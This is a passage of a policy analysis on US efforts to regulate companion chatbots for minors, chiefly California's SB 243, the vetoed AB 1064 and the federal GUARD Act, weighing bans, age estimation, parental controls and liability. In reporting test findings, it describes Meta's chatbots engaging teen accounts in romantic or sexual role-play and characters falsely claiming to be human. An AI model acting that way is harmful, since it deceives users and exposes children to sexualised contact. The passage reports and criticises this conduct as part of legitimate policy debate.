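One bill, written by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin, had a chance of passing before then. It would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Its text was in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The bill might help a child whom a predator found through Instagram. It is much less clear that it would help a child who had a sexual conversation with a chatbot, since there may have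 been no human abuser.

### California's laws

California followed New York in regulating companion chatbots by passing SB 243. State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced the bill in January 2025, before the Journal's article. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* says Adam Raine's death and Meta's leaked rules drew more public attention to it. The state Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1, and it became law on 13 October 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

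Some of its requirements protect users of all ages. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that a companion chatbot is human, the company must clearly disclose that it is not. The company must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to a crisis service, and it must publish the details. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that companies must report the number of crisis referrals to the state every year. Those reports could eventually provide figures that Meta has never released on crisis conversations, though they would not show how many conversations should have led to a referral.

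When a company knows a user is a minor, the law requires it to tell the user that the chatbot is AI and to repeat this at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break. The company must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that individuals can sue under the law without waiting for the attorney general to act.

SB 243 draws a line uncomfortably close to the one in Meta's old rules. It addresses explicit sex but does not generally ban romance with a minor, so a chatbot could still tell a 13-year-old that it loves her. Its protections for minors also apply only when the company "knows" a user is a minor, which leaves out a teenager who gave a false adult birth date unless the company learns the truth another way. Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, said the law was "basically a Nothing Burger" after industry pressure,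 according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. That seems too harsh, because the law does require a crisis procedure and lets families sue.

Steyer's group had wanted a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. The state attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation. The industry objected that the bill would deprive children of useful products such as AI tutors and programs that detect early signs of dyslexia, Newsday reported.

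Newsom feared that the bill could amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products. His fear had some basis in the wording, because training cannot rule out a harmful answer and a strict court might find almost any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of giving one. But the legislature had already narrowed the bill to the most serious harms, and it could have fixed the wording by requiring companies to meet a tested safety standard. Tech Policy Press reported that TechNet, an industry group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked Newsom for his "thoughtful consideration".

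Common Sense Media then tried to put its proposals to voters, and later backed a joint measure with OpenAI. On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed another set of children's online safety laws, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Session limits may help teenagers who talk to a companion all night, but they may not prevent romantic exchanges, which the Journal's testers often reached early in a conversation.

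State legislators have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper from a technology policy think tank in Washington. Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state laws would be hard for companies to follow and might not protect children.

### The disagreement over remedies

Nobody in this debate defends sexual conversations between chatbots and children. People disagree about whether to keep minors away from companion chatbots altogether or make the products safer, and about what other users would lose in either case.

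Supporters of a ban argue that the companies no longer deserve trust. At the committee vote on the GUARD Act, Senator Blumenthal said he was "done with 'trust us'", according to his office. Meta's record strongly supports this argument, since the company changed its rules on romance with children only after a reporter asked about them.

Ambrose replies that bans and content restrictions copy failed approaches from social media and cut children off from beneficial tools. Newsom made a similar point, calling it "imperative" that adolescents learn to interact safely with AI, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. But teenagers can learn this from a homework assistant, without using a chatbot that simulates romance. In Pew's survey, far more teenagers used chatbots for information and schoolwork than for companionship, so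 a ban limited to companions would affect most of them little, though a shy 15-year-old who practises conversation with a character would lose that practice.

Companion chatbots are hard to define in law because one product can be both a companion and a general assistant. Meta AI, for example, can explain photosynthesis and then role-play as a user's boyfriend. Banning such products would also remove their educational uses, while exempting general assistants would still allow the romantic role-play. It would be better to prohibit the behaviour in any chatbot, as the New Mexico court did when it ordered Meta to prevent romantic interactions with minors.

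Any rule for minors also raises the question of how a company learns a user's age. The GUARD Act would require age verification that preserves privacy, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. Adults could also have to prove their age, and some would reasonably hesitate to link their identity to conversations about their health or marriage. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups and privacy advocates criticised the bill's language as too broad, while Hawley called it "targeted".

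SB 243 avoids most of this by protecting only users whom the company knows to be minors. That leaves out children who lie about their age, and perhaps those who use a parent's account. Meta already estimates users' ages from their behaviour, so a law could require it to apply the stricter settings to probable minors without asking every adult for an ID. Some adults would get the teenagers' chatbot until they corrected the mistake, but that is a much smaller harm than a 13-year-old getting the adult one.

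Free speech is a more serious legal obstacle, since a rule against romantic conversation restricts what a chatbot may write. Supporters of age checks can cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding a Texas age-verification law for pornographic websites. That decision is a good precedent for keeping explicit role-play from minors, but a weaker one for restricting romantic messages that aren't pornographic, such as a chatbot's declaration of love to a 15-year-old. Courts might treat such messages differently from a love story in a book because the chatbot addresses the child directly and answers back. They have not settled how far the Constitution protects a language model's output.

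Disclosure duties raise fewer problems of this kind and would cost companies little. They would also prevent one harm that Common Sense Media found, which was Meta's characters telling teen accounts that they were real people. But a teenager who knows that a character is software can still grow attached to it or follow its advice about dieting. The three-hour reminder in SB 243 and the House bill would come too late to prevent most of the failures in the tests.

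Parental controls, which Ambrose favours and the CHATBOT Act would require, leave the decision to someone who knows the child, but they work badly when parents do not know that their child uses AI. Torney's testimony cited earlier Common Sense Media research in which about seven in ten teenagers reported using AI, but only 37% of their parents knew. A consent requirement would address this better than an optional setting, because teenagers could not use the chatbot until a parent agreed. But it could also keep out a teenager who has good reasons not to ask a parent, such as one who wants advice about violence at home.

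The case for liability is that it does not require legislators to predict every way a chatbot can fail. If families can sue, a company has a financial reason to find the failures itself, and a lawsuit can force it to disclose internal records, as New Mexico's did. But a family has to discover the conversation and show that it caused the harm. Companies' terms of service may also send such claims to private arbitration. In November 2026 Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill to prevent this when children are harmed online. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told their subcommittee that a right to sue means little if the case ends in secret arbitration, according to Mollenkamp.

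These remedies work best together. A rule against romantic and sexual role-play with minors would set the standard, age estimation would help apply it to more of the children who lie about their age, and liability would give Meta a reason to comply. Parental controls and notices can help but should not be the main protection, because a child's safety would then depend on a parent finding the settings or the child heeding a warning.

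### Effects on teenagers who used Meta's chatbots

The spring 2025 letters to Meta changed little. The company had already restricted sexual role-play on teen accounts when Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote, and its rules still allowed romance for months after the states' deadline.

The officials' pressure in August probably had more effect. Meta removed the passages about children before any of that month's letters arrived, so Reuters deserves the credit for that change. But Meta's broader measures of 29 August came within two weeks of Hawley's investigation, the letter from Schatz's group and the warning from 44 attorneys general. Common Sense Media had published its assessment the day before, so the officials' influence cannot be separated from the testers'. The officials had at least made it harder for Meta to stop at deleting a few passages.

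*Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry* (Parisi, 2025) connects the parental controls Meta announced in October 2025 with the FTC's orders, which the company had received about five weeks earlier. The FTC had asked what Meta did to limit teenagers' use and inform parents, so announcing new controls before the answers were due would have been convenient for Meta. If the orders did influence Meta, teenagers gained little directly, because the company still had not released the controls on AI characters when it blocked teenagers from using the characters.

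SB 243 may have contributed to Meta's decision to pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. The law took effect three weeks before Meta announced the pause, which reduced the number of minors to whom the new duties applied. But the law covers only California, the pause was worldwide, and Meta has never cited the law as a reason. The approaching trial in New Mexico is a more convincing explanation, though SB 243 could have added to the case for acting in January.

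SB 243 is the only one of these laws and bills known to be in force with rules on both suicidal users and explicit content for minors. If Meta AI counts as a companion chatbot under the law, a suicidal user in California is entitled to a referral to a crisis service. In most other states, teenagers who still use Meta AI depend largely on Meta's own policy. Enforcement could change that sooner than legislation. On the day of Meta's settlement with the states over social media, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).
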